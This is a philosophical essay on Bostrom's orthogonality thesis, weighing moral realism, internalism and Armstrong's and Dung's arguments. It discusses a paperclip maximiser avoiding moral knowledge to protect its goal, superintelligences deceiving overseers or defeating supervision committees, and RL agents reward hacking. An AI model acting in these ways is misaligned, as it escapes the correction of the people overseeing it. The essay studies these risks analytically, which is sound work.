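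It might even avoid moral knowledge on purpose. Suppose a maximiser expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it stays ignorant. Comprehending morality would help it deal with people and raise the figure to 1,100, but there is a probability $p$ that it would then give up paperclips altogether. By learning, it can expect

$$1{,}100 \times (1 - p)$$

paperclips, which is less than 1,000 whenever $p$ is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. Information never has negative value in models that treat the agent's goal as fixed, but here learning might change the goal. People who like bacon avoid films about slaughterhouses for much the same reason. The more certain it is that moral knowledge motivates, the better the machine's reason to avoid it. The plan works only if the machine can recognise the dangerous knowledge before acquiring it, and a realist may doubt that it could predict people well while looking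 away from so much of what guides them.

### If moral facts explain nothing

Many realists deny that moral facts are natural facts. The philosopher Max Khan Hayward lists Parfit, Scanlon, Nagel and Enoch among the supporters of this view, called non-naturalism. He argues that a non-naturalist must accept that you could be right about every natural, causal fact about your partner and your history together and still be wrong that your partner matters. Hayward thinks that holding such a conditional attitude toward someone you love is a moral betrayal, and that believing non-naturalism therefore involves doing something immoral.

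Whatever one makes of that charge, the consequence is close to what Bostrom needs. A non-naturalist usually adds that moral facts don't cause anything. Let $D$ be a complete description of the natural facts, and let $M$ be a moral fact that has no effects. For any plan $a$ and outcome $o$,

$$P(o \mid a, D, M) = P(o \mid a, D).$$

Adding the moral fact $M$ changes no prediction, so learning $M$ can't improve the agent's choice of plan unless $M$ is part of what it wants. An agent that wanted to do the right thing would care about $M$, but it would already have a moral goal. It doesn't help the realist that real agents know only part of $D$, because an agent can't use $M$ to infer the missing natural facts if $M$ leaves no traces it can detect.

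A machine therefore cannot learn moral facts of this kind through prediction. Humans cannot either, but most non-naturalists think that humans know at least some moral truths. They have to explain how, and that explanation will affect what they can say about machines.

Some moral realists argue that human moral beliefs began roughly in the right place because evolution led people to value survival and avoid pain, and survival is in fact good and pain is in fact bad. If this is the explanation, an agent that began by valuing paperclips lacks that advantage, and more intelligence won't supply it. The explanation would therefore strongly support Bostrom's view that an intelligent agent could miss objective moral facts.

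Others appeal to reason and compare ethics with mathematics. Numbers don't cause anything either, but a machine that plans well must know arithmetic and probably calculus. If agents see mathematical and moral truths through the same faculty, Bostrom's agent could not lack the faculty for moral truths and still know mathematics. This is a more serious challenge to his reply than any argument about prediction.

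Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* similarly suggests finding out which methods work best on questions whose answers people can verify, and then using them on philosophical questions whose answers nobody can verify. The methods that work best on the first kind are likely to work best on the second as well. Mathematicians also prove many theorems that nobody needs for planning, so an ability can extend beyond the uses that made it worth having. A machine with a general talent for abstract argument might well be good at ethics.

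However, the comparison with mathematics has a weak point. A mathematical mistake tends to lead to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, but a false moral view may lead to neither. "More paperclips are always better" is not contradictory, and an agent can adjust its other evaluations to agree with it. Someone who starts from the view that suffering is bad can reach a different but equally consistent view in the same way. Better reasoning would make each of them more consistent without making them agree. Lu reports a related warning from Klincewicz and Frank that an AI built as a "moral microscope" to detect objective moral facts may mistake a bias for a fact if there is no reliable account of how anyone knows moral facts.

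The realist may be right that reasoning does more than remove contradictions and sometimes lets people grasp something new. But the realist needs this to be true of every possible mind that is good at choosing means, including one whose builders gave it only as much mathematics as making paperclips requires. The comparison with mathematics makes it plausible that moral insight often comes with intelligence, but doesn't establish that it always does.

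### Whether a smarter mind would see that pleasure matters

Other realists on the forums argue from how intelligent a superintelligence would be, rather than from theory. They describe a mind millions of times cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann, able to think through libraries of argument in minutes, and say it would surely notice that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. Defenders of Bostrom tend to answer that they can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. The realists reply that they can easily imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, and that there have been a few, but that nobody expects a superintelligence to reject evolution, since it would reason too well.

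Imagining a combination of traits does prove little. But a biologist who rejects evolution will make bad predictions about fossils and about which bacteria will survive an antibiotic. The maximiser can know how strongly people want pleasure, what they will give up for it, and what happens in their brains when they get it. If the goodness of pleasure has some further effect, the maximiser has a reason to look into it, as it did with injustice in the mine. If it has none, missing it won't make the maximiser's predictions any worse.

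A realist may say that people learn that pleasure is good by feeling it, not by making predictions. This seems the best reply, and it explains why the claim about pleasure is much more convincing than one about the duty to keep promises. But it also implies that a machine that felt nothing would lack something it needed to comprehend a moral fact, which is the possibility Bostrom described. The realist can answer that such a machine might infer the value of pleasure from what people tell it, or make itself conscious to find out why people value it. A human explorer who met a civilisation devoted to some unfamiliar experience would probably want to try it, but a paperclip maximiser would try it only if it expected that to lead to more paperclips. Even if it did feel pleasure, it would need a further argument to get from the value of its own pleasure to the value of anyone else's.

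*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* adds the premise that moral beliefs constrain final goals, and concludes only that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral, which is more cautious than its title suggests. It argues against Armstrong's claim that intelligence puts extremely little constraint on goals. It acknowledges in a footnote that the argument doesn't work against the weaker claim that a paperclip-making agent is possible, which is closer to Bostrom's "in principle" claim.

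Commenters pointed to the same weakness. One accepted that a superintelligence might be more likely to find the moral facts, but noted that a machine barely able to overpower humanity could still be far less intelligent than one certain to find them. Another asked what would follow if humans are badly wrong about morality, since the correct moral beliefs could then look almost arbitrary to them. The original argument still has some value, because if realism is true and the tendency is strong, someone who knew only that a machine was very intelligent would have some reason to expect better goals from it.

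In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't assume that a superintelligence lacks moral knowledge or can't reconsider its goals in light of it. Because of goal-content integrity, a paperclip maximiser would usually have no instrumental reason to change its goal, even if it knew the goal was immoral.

This avoids the dispute about whether moral facts explain anything, but Dung can't combine it with everything Bostrom granted. If moral facts motivate whoever fully comprehends them, the maximiser would acquire a moral motive whether or not it had an instrumental reason to want one. A defender who grants that the maximiser knows all moral facts therefore has to deny that this knowledge must motivate it, or argue that the motive could be too weak to change its goal.

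## Whether knowing what is right would supply the motive

A paperclip maximiser that knew everything about ethics could explain why killing people is wrong better than any human philosopher, and still kill the residents of a town to build a factory there. An externalist can say that this machine knows killing is wrong and doesn't care, but an internalist can't. The realist's objection to Bostrom depends on whether internalism implies that such a machine is impossible or only that it must be described differently.

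Both sides accept that moral judgments usually motivate people, but this connection would be certain to hold for a machine with a very different psychology only if it were a necessary one.

### How tightly judgment and motive are tied

The simple version of internalism, as *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* calls it, holds that a moral judgment always brings some motivation. Dung calls a view of this kind strong internalism. Eggers (2015), in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, calls it "unconditional" because the link between judgment and motivation holds whatever else is true of the person.

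Depression is an obvious problem for strong internalism. A woman who has been ill for months may think she ought to visit her dying friend but feel no inclination to go. A strong internalist has to say that she doesn't really think she ought to go. Conditional internalism avoids this by limiting the link between moral judgment and motivation to people who are psychologically normal, practically rational, or similar. On this view, she does think she ought to go, and her illness explains why the thought doesn't move her.

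Many internalists also think the motive is defeasible, meaning that something else, such as the diner's hunger, can outweigh it. This is separate from whether the link between judgment and motive is conditional, since a judgment could always come with a motive even if other motives often outweigh it.

| Form of internalism | If a superintelligence sincerely judges that killing is wrong |
|---|---|
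| Strong, and the motive always wins | It won't kill |
| Strong, but other motives can win | It has some motive not to kill, and may kill anyway |
| Conditional on normal psychology | It may have no such motive |
| Conditional on practical rationality | It has the motive if it is rational in the required sense |

Only the version in the first row makes the machine safe, and it goes well beyond the definition of strong internalism, which requires only some motivation. Häggström's Tall Order depends on this version. If other motives can outweigh the moral one, an overriding desire for paperclips is enough to get people killed.

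The condition about normal psychology gives little protection, because it isn't clear what would be normal for a machine. If a company made a thousand identical paperclip maximisers, indifference to wrongdoing would be normal among them. If "normal" means "like a healthy human", the machines fail the condition.

Practical rationality looks more promising for the realist. If it meant only skill in choosing means, a superintelligence would have a great deal of it by Bostrom's definition, and its moral judgments would then motivate it. But it is hard to see why anyone would accept internalism with that condition. A driver who agrees that it's wrong to park in a disabled space, and parks there without any reluctance, may still be choosing effective means to his ends. To call him irrational, the internalist has to count being moved by one's own moral judgments as part of being rational. That is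 thick rationality, which Bostrom's agents can lack. It also makes internalism nearly empty, since it would then amount to the claim that moral judgments motivate people who are motivated by their moral judgments.

Strong internalism is also ambiguous. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defines it as the view that someone who judges that they ought to do something necessarily "has a reason or is motivated" to do it. A heavy smoker has a reason to stop even if he doesn't want to. If internalism guaranteed only a reason, the maximiser could have an excellent reason to spare the town and no inclination to act on it. Dung therefore focuses on the version about motivation and, to make defending Bostrom harder, assumes that the strong form is true.

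### Dung's argument about sincere judgment

Dung sets out to answer the realist's argument that a superintelligence would know the objective moral truths, would therefore judge that it ought to act on them, and, given strong internalism, would then be motivated to do so.

Dung replies that this treats internalism as a prediction about what moral judgments will cause. Internalism is a claim about concepts, specifically about what must be true of someone for them to count as having made a moral judgment. Similarly, a widow must have lost a spouse, but that follows from the meaning of "widow" and gives us no reason to expect any married person to die soon.

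A little logic makes the point clearer. Let $J$ mean that an agent sincerely judges an act to be wrong, and $M$ that it has some motive not to do it. The box means "necessarily". Strong internalism is the claim on the left, and it is logically equivalent to the claim on the right:

$$\Box(J \rightarrow M) \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \Box(\neg M \rightarrow \neg J)$$

If sincerely judging an act to be wrong requires having a motive not to do it, then an agent without that motive has not sincerely made the judgment, whatever else it has done. This restricts which agents we can describe as judging the act to be wrong. It doesn't imply that an intelligent agent will have the motive, although it can look like a guarantee that any agent that works out what is right will be motivated to do it.

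Dung then turns to the amoralist, who is usually a problem for internalists. The example is a person with an excellent theoretical grasp of morality, perhaps a professor of moral philosophy, who writes good papers on ethics and gives friends sound moral advice but feels no motivation to act morally. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that the professor's statements express genuine moral judgments.

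In Dung's view, the professor's judgments don't count as genuine moral judgments because they don't play the right role in motivating the professor. This has nothing to do with a lack of intelligence. The same applies to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation. Strong internalism allows this and implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgment, which Dung does not find comforting.

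I think Dung's reply succeeds, though it is a bit harsh to say that the opposing argument rests on a misunderstanding of internalism. The argument is valid. If a superintelligence must make sincere moral judgments, and strong internalism is true, then it must have moral motives. But Dung makes the first premise much harder to defend. It seemed plausible because we imagined the machine getting the right answers, and an amoralist can get the right answers too. The realist now has to show that intelligence guarantees moral judgment in the internalist's demanding sense, which requires having the motive as well.

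Some internalists would object that their view is about a real psychological state, not about words. They think moral judgment motivates people by its very nature, much as water is H₂O by its nature, whatever anyone means by "water". They may be right, but knowing the nature of moral judgment isn't enough to work out which machines make such judgments, just as knowing that water is H₂O isn't enough to work out which planets have it.

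### What the amoralist's words mean

If the amoralist isn't making a moral judgment, the internalist has to explain what the amoralist is doing when he says "killing is wrong". Dung mentions two explanations, one of them from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who suggested that such a person may use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. A wine merchant who can't stand wine may tell a customer that one Burgundy is better than another, meaning that people who like wine prefer it. He is reporting a standard he doesn't share. In the same way, the amoralist's "wrong" may mean "what people call wrong".

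This fits a superintelligent moral philosopher less well than a machine that has learned to predict what humans say about morality. Suppose the philosopher concludes, against almost everyone's opinion, that it is wrong to keep goldfish, and its argument gradually persuades people. It can't have meant that people call this wrong, because almost nobody did at the time. An internalist could say it meant that people would call it wrong if they thought about it long enough. But a sincere campaigner for goldfish might defend the claim with exactly the same argument, which makes it harder to insist that only the campaigner really means that keeping goldfish is wrong.

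On the second account, which Dung takes from Bromwich (2016), the amoralist lacks real competence with moral terms. We might well say that someone who can recognise every checkmate but has no idea that checkmate ends the game doesn't know what checkmate is. An internalist can say the same of someone who recognises every wrong act but doesn't see that wrong acts are to be avoided.

A superintelligence unmoved by morality would still know how people use "wrong" to guide what they do. It would be like a chess player who knows that checkmate ends the game but doesn't mind losing. The player has the concept of checkmate and only lacks an interest in winning. An externalist would say roughly the same about the amoralist, who understands morality but has no interest in acting on it.

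It may not matter much whether internalists or externalists are right. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* argues that their dispute is a false dichotomy, caused by an ambiguity in "belief". Ordinary people work with two notions of belief: roughly, to believe something thinly is to take it as true, while thick belief also involves feeling or commitment. ("Thick" has a different meaning in "thick rationality".) The maximiser could then believe thinly that killing is wrong without believing it thickly. If that diagnosis is correct, the internalist and the externalist can agree on everything the machine does and differ only over which notion of belief they have in mind. The realist needs to show that every intelligent agent has the thicker kind of belief, and how people ordinarily use a word can't show that.

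### Sincere judgment and full comprehension

In his hedge about full comprehension, Bostrom grants the realist that fully comprehending what is right necessarily gives an agent a motive. Dung grants the same about sincerely judging that something is right. Both then deny that intelligence is enough to give an agent that comprehension or judgment.

Bostrom and Dung differ over why the agent falls short. Bostrom suggests that the agent also lacks some faculty, and that this would explain why the moral facts don't motivate it. A realist can ask what this faculty is and whether a sufficiently intelligent agent would have it or build it. Dung doesn't need a missing faculty, because on strong internalism, lacking the motive is enough to show that the agent isn't making a sincere judgment, even if it has every ability that a moral philosopher has.

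If fully comprehending moral facts includes being moved by them, Bostrom's concession that full comprehension motivates is trivially true. His hedge then amounts to much the same as Dung's reply, and Bostrom, like Dung, doesn't need to suppose that the agent lacks a faculty.

Bostrom's hedge also differs from internalism in that it concerns comprehending moral facts, and so applies only to true moral judgments, while internalism covers any sincere moral judgment, true or false. An inquisitor who sincerely judged that he ought to burn heretics had, on this view, a motive to burn them. Likewise, a machine that sincerely judged that it ought to fill the world with paperclips would have a moral motive to do so, in addition to any desire for paperclips it already had. If internalism is true, then, a machine's sincere moral judgments make it safer only if they are accurate, and make it more dangerous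 if they are mistaken.

### Whether the amoralist is missing knowledge

The realist can turn Dung's reply into an objection. If the maximiser has no genuine moral concepts, it can't think some thoughts that most ten-year-olds can. An agent that can't grasp a whole class of truths lacks knowledge, so it is less than fully intelligent, and a real superintelligence wouldn't have this gap.

The amoralist machine can pass any examination in ethics, predict what a conscientious person would do, and find the flaw in a bad moral argument. Missing knowledge normally leads to mistakes, as when a doctor who doesn't understand infection eventually gives the wrong treatment. The machine's only failure is that it doesn't act on its answers, which is what one would expect of an agent that had the knowledge but lacked the motive.

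The realist may answer, correctly, that an agent can have every fact and still lack some knowledge. A robot might have a perfect plan of its warehouse, showing the position of all forty robots. The plan shows that robot 17 is about to roll off a loading dock. The robot can answer any question about the plan, but it keeps going because it doesn't know that it is robot 17. When it finds out, it changes its behaviour at once, though its picture of the warehouse stays the same. Perhaps an agent that grasps that an act is wrong will likewise stop, even though grasping this adds nothing to its description of the world.

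That is the best version of the rejoinder I can construct, and it shows that knowledge can be closely tied to action without adding to an agent's description of the world. But the robot needs to know which robot it is whatever its goals are. A robot that collects boxes and a robot that destroys them will both do badly if they fall off the dock, so this knowledge belongs to intelligence in Bostrom's sense. By contrast, a paperclip maximiser that grasped the wrongness of killing in the way that stops an agent from killing would make fewer paperclips, so lacking that knowledge doesn't make it a worse planner.

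The realist could still insist that the machine is less intelligent. Suppose two machines predict and plan equally well and give the same answers about ethics, but only one of them cares about the answers. Calling that one more intelligent makes caring about the right things part of what "intelligent" means. The orthogonality thesis would then be false, but only by definition, and Bostrom's critics had accused him of winning by definition. Changing the definition also wouldn't protect people from the machine that doesn't care.

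The rejoinder does expose one weak point in Dung's argument. Dung claims that on all the internalist accounts, the reason amoralists don't make genuine moral judgments is independent of their intelligence. This is plausible for the inverted-commas account, since the wine merchant may be very clever. It is less obvious for the account on which amoralists are incompetent with moral terms, because failing to grasp a concept is usually an intellectual failing. Someone who couldn't grasp the concept of force, for example, would be bad at physics. Dung is right if the missing motive is the only sign of the incompetence, but if there is something else amoralists don't understand, a realist could argue that more intelligence would let them understand it.

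Human amoralists might help settle whether knowing what is right supplies the motive to do it, but the evidence is ambiguous. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, cites psychopaths' cognitive deficits as evidence that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to other features of their surroundings together. If so, psychopaths are poor examples of people who understand everything but don't care. But Railton's evidence is about human development, and Dung notes that Railton doesn't claim every possible superintelligence would be moral.

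### How many philosophers hold both views

The realist's argument needs both realism and internalism. Dung describes its premises as reasonably popular, citing figures for metaethicists from a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. The totals for all 1,785 respondents, given in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, are similar.

| Accept or lean towards | Metaethicists, as Dung reports them | All respondents |
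|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 62.07% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% | 26.12% |
| Internalism | 41.18% | 41.01% |
| Externalism | 44.80% | 39.33% |

The percentages leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know enough about it (66 for realism and 356 for internalism). Respondents could also endorse more than one answer.

Both views have enough support in these figures that a defender of Bostrom can't simply dismiss the objection. The figures don't measure how many philosophers accept both. If the same metaethicists answered both questions, the share who accept both could be anywhere from about 7%, the smallest overlap the two percentages allow, to about 41%, if every internalist is a realist. If the views were independent of each other, the share would be about 27% (0.6535 × 0.4118).

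Realism and internalism probably aren't independent. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely to be externalists, which is to be expected, since internalists who accept Hume's theory have reason to deny that moral judgments report facts. The share of metaethicists who accept both realism and internalism is then below 27%, but perhaps not by much. The survey's page on moral motivation, which covers all respondents, lists no correlation stronger than 0.22 between internalism and any other view, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. A negative correlation of 0.22 would lower the 27% to about 22%. So probably no more than about a quarter of metaethicists accept both of the views that the objection combines.

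Opinion may also be moving away from internalism. In the departments that the survey compares over time, support for internalism fell from 34.91% in 2009 to 29.63% in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%. These figures are lower than those in the table because they include people who skipped the question or weren't familiar with it.

Even people who accept both views may not accept the form of internalism that the objection requires. The survey question was only "internalism or externalism?", with no form specified, and 6.30% of respondents replied that it was too unclear to answer. A philosopher who thinks that depression can remove a moral motive, or that hunger can outweigh one, could still have chosen "internalism".

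## How much a claim of possibility establishes

The orthogonality thesis holds for a paperclip maximiser as long as such a machine is possible, whether or not an internalist would call its moral judgments sincere. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal could exist, not which ones will. In his fourth footnote, Bostrom writes that almost any combination is "logically possible". He adds that this doesn't make it "practically easy" to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even for people who know how to build the intelligence.

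Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A mountain of solid gold is logically possible, but a married bachelor isn't. This is a weak requirement, and many philosophers think that some things meet it and still couldn't exist. "Water without hydrogen" isn't a contradiction in terms, but because water turned out to be made of hydrogen and oxygen, there couldn't be any. A moral realist can say the same about a superintelligence with no grasp of right and wrong. Bostrom can reply that he has stipulated what he means by intelligence, but we can't learn from a stipulation what else the skill depends on.

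Bostrom's reply to the moral realist is weaker still, because he claims only that the thesis "could still be true" if an agent could plan perfectly without fully comprehending moral facts. Before 1994, a mathematician could say that Fermat's last theorem might have a counterexample, since nobody had proved it, but the proof showed that a counterexample had never been possible. Similarly, Bostrom shows that moral realism alone doesn't refute the thesis, but he doesn't show that the agent he describes is possible.

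Bostrom says in the paper's abstract that he will argue only "briefly" for the thesis, and he mostly answers objections to it. Answering the known objections to a claim does not show that it is true, so a defender would want a direct argument as well.

### Armstrong's direct argument

Stuart Armstrong argued for the orthogonality thesis in a 2013 paper in *Analysis and Metaphysics*. He thinks the word "intelligence" has too many connotations and would prefer "efficiency", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He keeps the usual word but treats "superintelligence" and "superefficient algorithm" as synonyms.

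Some of the argument's persuasiveness comes from the change of word, because it sounds plausible that all rational beings would come to share a morality but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would carry out the same task. Armstrong repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks skill alone leads to kindness, but the realist thinks understanding does, and a chess computer has no understanding of hunger.

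Armstrong also lists brilliant scientists of very different characters, including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. Like Aaronson's observation about intellectuals and the Nazis, the list covers only humans. But it helps Armstrong more than Aaronson's observation helps the other side, because a claim of possibility needs only one example. Ishii shows that a mind can be clever by human standards and have monstrous aims. A realist has to say that the connection between intelligence and morality starts at some level of intelligence above his.

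Since anyone can make an intelligent agent less intelligent, Armstrong has to show only that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal are possible. He begins with agents that could exist in theory. AIXI, an ideal learner that nobody can build, works with any reward signal, and so would an adviser outside the universe that computed the future and told an obedient agent what to do. Armstrong then imagines such an unbuildable agent designing a machine that could exist in the real world and would achieve the agent's goal as well as possible.

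This thought experiment shows less than it seems to, because Armstrong's conclusion holds only if the designer succeeds, and the realist denies that it would. If no efficient machine in our universe could have the goal of making paperclips, even a perfect designer would fail to find one. A designer that loved paperclips might also be best served by a machine with some other goal, such as pleasing its maker.

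Armstrong supports the step by listing what someone who denies the thesis must accept. There must be some goal, $G$, that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. A human society would fail to design such an algorithm even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive. As the motive, Armstrong suggests a threat from a powerful being who promises never to use the algorithm, so that nobody has a moral objection to designing it. Alien societies would fail too, and neither reward training nor evolution could produce the algorithm. Armstrong also counts a society as a kind of algorithm, so someone who denies the thesis must accept that even a rich and determined society could not achieve $G$ by its own efforts.

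He finds these claims extraordinarily strong but admits that the later ones follow from the first and only illustrate it, which limits their force. Anyone who knows there is no largest prime number will also agree that a million years of searching won't find it. The claim about societies is the exception, because history bears on it directly. Human societies have organised conquest and genocide very efficiently. A realist could answer that these societies were far from superintelligent and that many of their members acted from fear or false beliefs, but this again places the supposed connection at a level of intelligence nobody has observed.

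### Machines that people could build

Armstrong next considers machines of about human intelligence. He thinks that if anyone has ever had a goal, however cruel or odd, people who could build an AI could build one with that goal, perhaps by copying that person's brain. They could then alter the goal. More speculatively, they might take the mind of a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and make it obsessed with paperclips instead.

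One of Armstrong's proposals builds on the observation that a person with a gun to their head will do almost anything and is no less intelligent for it. He suggests combining the gunman and the victim in a single machine. A simple part checks whether the number of paperclips is rising and is set to erase the rest of the machine if it isn't. The rest is intelligent and its main goal is to survive, so the whole machine makes paperclips.

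One could object that the clever part only wants to survive and makes paperclips as a means. Armstrong's informal test for having a goal is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and by that test the whole machine has the goal of making paperclips. Like Bostrom's definition of intelligence, the test concerns a machine's effects on the world, so it suits an argument about danger but won't satisfy a philosopher who wants to know what the machine values.

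Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable when applied to superintelligences that people might build, because the process that produces them might not be able to give them every goal. He distinguishes two ways for the thesis to fail. "Incompleteness" means that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. "Convergence" is the stronger claim that all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals. Danaher had raised a worry similar to incompleteness in 2012, asking whether some goals might be incompatible with very high intelligence, given that complicated goals are incompatible with very low intelligence.

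Convergence would have to occur even when people tried to prevent it. Someone with an immoral goal who expected a superintelligence to drift towards morality would design it not to care about morality. Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that every such attempt would fail for the vast majority of goals, even when the designers knew what to guard against. He concedes that this argument is weaker against Incompleteness.

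Armstrong also describes several ways to put a superintelligence to work for an arbitrary goal. Much as in Yudkowsky's recipe, someone could connect an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, to a human-level machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine would use it to find the action that produces the most paperclips. Or a committee of human-level machines could supervise everything a superintelligence did. Or the owners of a kind superintelligence could promise it a wonderful reward for a day's work on paperclips, switch it off that evening, and start again the next morning with a fresh copy. Armstrong says that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that no such trick would ever work.

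Many people who worry about AI believe some of the claims that Armstrong wants deniers to find embarrassing. They fear that a superintelligence could trick any overseer, and that nobody could think of a reliable way to control it. Armstrong himself says that the committee would fail against a fantastically superhuman machine. A kind machine that works for a reward still has kindness as its final goal, so it is an example of dangerous behaviour but not obviously of the combination that Bostrom described.

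### Whether this answers the realist

Armstrong sets aside the literature on moral realism for two reasons. Philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and whether it is true, and no experiment can currently settle the matter, whereas his question about which motives people could program into an AI is mainly empirical. He also hopes that studying machines will offer new insight into the philosophy. Nobody expects the prospect of deaths to stop a cruise missile's trigger from detonating it, but Armstrong wonders whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently. He thinks that studying increasingly efficient systems might show which agents moral arguments can influence.

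The two questions partly depend on each other. If a realist is right that every sufficiently intelligent agent must discover moral facts and act on them, there are motives that nobody could program into a superintelligence. Conversely, if engineers can build a superintelligence that knowingly does wrong without hesitation, some premise in the realist's argument is false, even if nobody can tell which. So Armstrong can legitimately approach the dispute from the engineering side, as long as his evidence about what engineers could build doesn't assume that the realist is wrong.

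A moral realist can say that an oracle intelligent enough to be worth consulting would also know the moral facts and would refuse to help, as a pharmacist would refuse to advise a poisoner. This reply is consistent, and Armstrong gives no argument against the moral theory behind it. But weather services already run programs that forecast storms and have no moral concerns. The realist has to explain why better and wider prediction would eventually require a conscience, and moral realism alone doesn't explain that.

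So Armstrong mainly shifts the burden of proof. He stated this aim in an earlier draft, writing that the paper would succeed if it forced people who expect a clever AI to work out the right morality to argue for this instead of assuming it. He also proposed treating the thesis as established for theoretical agents until someone named a goal and gave strong arguments that no efficient agent could have it. He dropped that proposal from the published version. There he also replaced the draft's claim that people could give a human-level AI "any goal" with one about "an extremely broad spectrum of goals", and admitted that the results don't "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build.

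Shifting the burden is reasonable against someone who merely assumes that intelligence brings goodness, but less effective against a realist who has an argument. Armstrong mentions one such opponent, András Kornai, who relies on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's view that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being or contradict itself. Armstrong doesn't examine Gewirth's reasoning. If that reasoning is sound, Armstrong's list describes surprising consequences of a true theory.

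### From possible to likely

Even a complete proof of the thesis would not show how often intelligent machines will have bad goals. Critics on AI risk forums complain that defenders of the thesis switch between three claims without noticing. The weakest is that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance of such a superintelligence. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are unrelated, so a superintelligence is almost certain to have goals incompatible with human survival. According to these critics, Bostrom and Armstrong argue only for the weakest claim, but people cite them in support of the others. The name adds to the confusion, since many statisticians would take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

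The table gives invented figures for three worlds in which people have built many machines.

| World | Share of ordinary machines with harmful goals | Share of superintelligences with harmful goals |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence makes no difference | 50% | 50% |
| Intelligence goes with better goals | 50% | 1% |
| Intelligence goes with worse goals | 50% | 99% |

Bostrom's thesis could be true in all three worlds. Someone who learned that a machine was superintelligent should be relieved in the second and alarmed in the third, but they couldn't work out from the thesis which world they live in.

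Defenders sometimes support the boldest claim by adding that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival. That would settle the matter only if people chose a machine's goals at random from all the possible ones, which they don't. The critics suggest several reasons why intelligence and decent goals might go together in practice: most developers don't want to kill everyone, copying human brains might turn out to be the easiest way to build a superintelligence, and a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real concern for others. The critics don't claim that any of these is likely, only that the thesis doesn't count against them.

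Dung makes a similar distinction in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* If moral learning and other learning depend on each other, as Railton suggests, a superintelligence might be very likely, but not certain, to have good goals. This is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but Dung thinks it conflicts with the spirit of the thesis and would undermine the argument that AI threatens human existence.

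Bostrom mostly avoids confusing possibility with likelihood, since he concludes only that nobody should assume a superintelligence will be benevolent. He does say that machines can have goals as bizarre as counting sand "even (indeed especially)" when they are superintelligent, but nothing in the thesis supports "especially", except perhaps that a cleverer machine can have a more complicated goal. His remark that simple goals would be easier to build in than human values is about likelihood and needs its own evidence. The advice in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* to act "as if" the thesis were true also needs its own evidence, because precautions make sense only against dangers with some real probability. People eat bread, for example, even though it is logically possible that it is poisonous.

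The critics also accuse Armstrong of arguing against too strong a claim. Convergence is about all superintelligences of human design, so someone can reject it and still expect most of them to be decent. This is a fair criticism of his argument as a guide to the future. He also invites confusion by saying that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which could mean either that few combinations are impossible or that intelligence is poor evidence about goals. Elsewhere he is more careful, saying that Incompleteness alone would contradict the thesis, as the critics acknowledge, and that the first AIs will come from a specific team aiming at a narrow range of goals. He thinks that for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

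### Strong and weak orthogonality

The chance that an intelligent machine keeps a strange goal may also depend on its surroundings. Miller and colleagues, whose paperclip maximiser might rewrite its goals to win the trust of others, point out that "can freely vary" is ambiguous. Let $C(i, g, e)$ mean that an agent with intelligence $i$ can have final goal $g$ in environment $e$. Leaving aside the few exceptions that "more or less" allows for, the two readings are:

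$$\text{Strong:}\quad \forall i\, \forall g\, \forall e\; C(i,g,e) \qquad\qquad \text{Weak:}\quad \forall i\, \forall g\, \exists e\; C(i,g,e)$$

The strong reading of the orthogonality thesis is that every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, while the weak reading is that each combination is possible in at least one environment. The weak reading allows some environments to rule out some combinations, just as polar bears and cacti both exist but cannot live in all the same places.

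Miller and colleagues argue that the strong reading fails where machines compete fiercely. Suppose each machine meets a random rival every day and can inspect its goals, and both do better if they can trust each other. A machine that gives more weight to treating its partners well, and less to paperclips, attracts more cooperation and so gets more resources. If the machines barely have enough to survive, any that keeps much of its original goal will die out, and the survivors may all end up with nearly the same goals. They could avoid this by agreeing to limit how far they change their goals, but each would be tempted to cheat.

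These examples don't affect the weak reading, as the paper says, and "in principle" suggests that Bostrom meant the weak reading. They also offer people little comfort, because the machines converge on whatever helps them survive among other machines, which needn't include kindness to humans. Miller and colleagues also accept that the thesis applies in full to a machine far more powerful than anything around it, since such a machine doesn't have to care how others treat it. People who worry about a single superintelligence taking over usually have this situation in mind.

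### Evidence from trained systems

Dung thinks current AI research gives some reason to believe that goals and abilities are independent in practice. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the system learns to get high scores. The same methods can produce great skill at earning almost any kind of reward, including badly chosen ones. For example, some systems trained to play video games learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as the designers intended, and becoming more skilful didn't make them stop.

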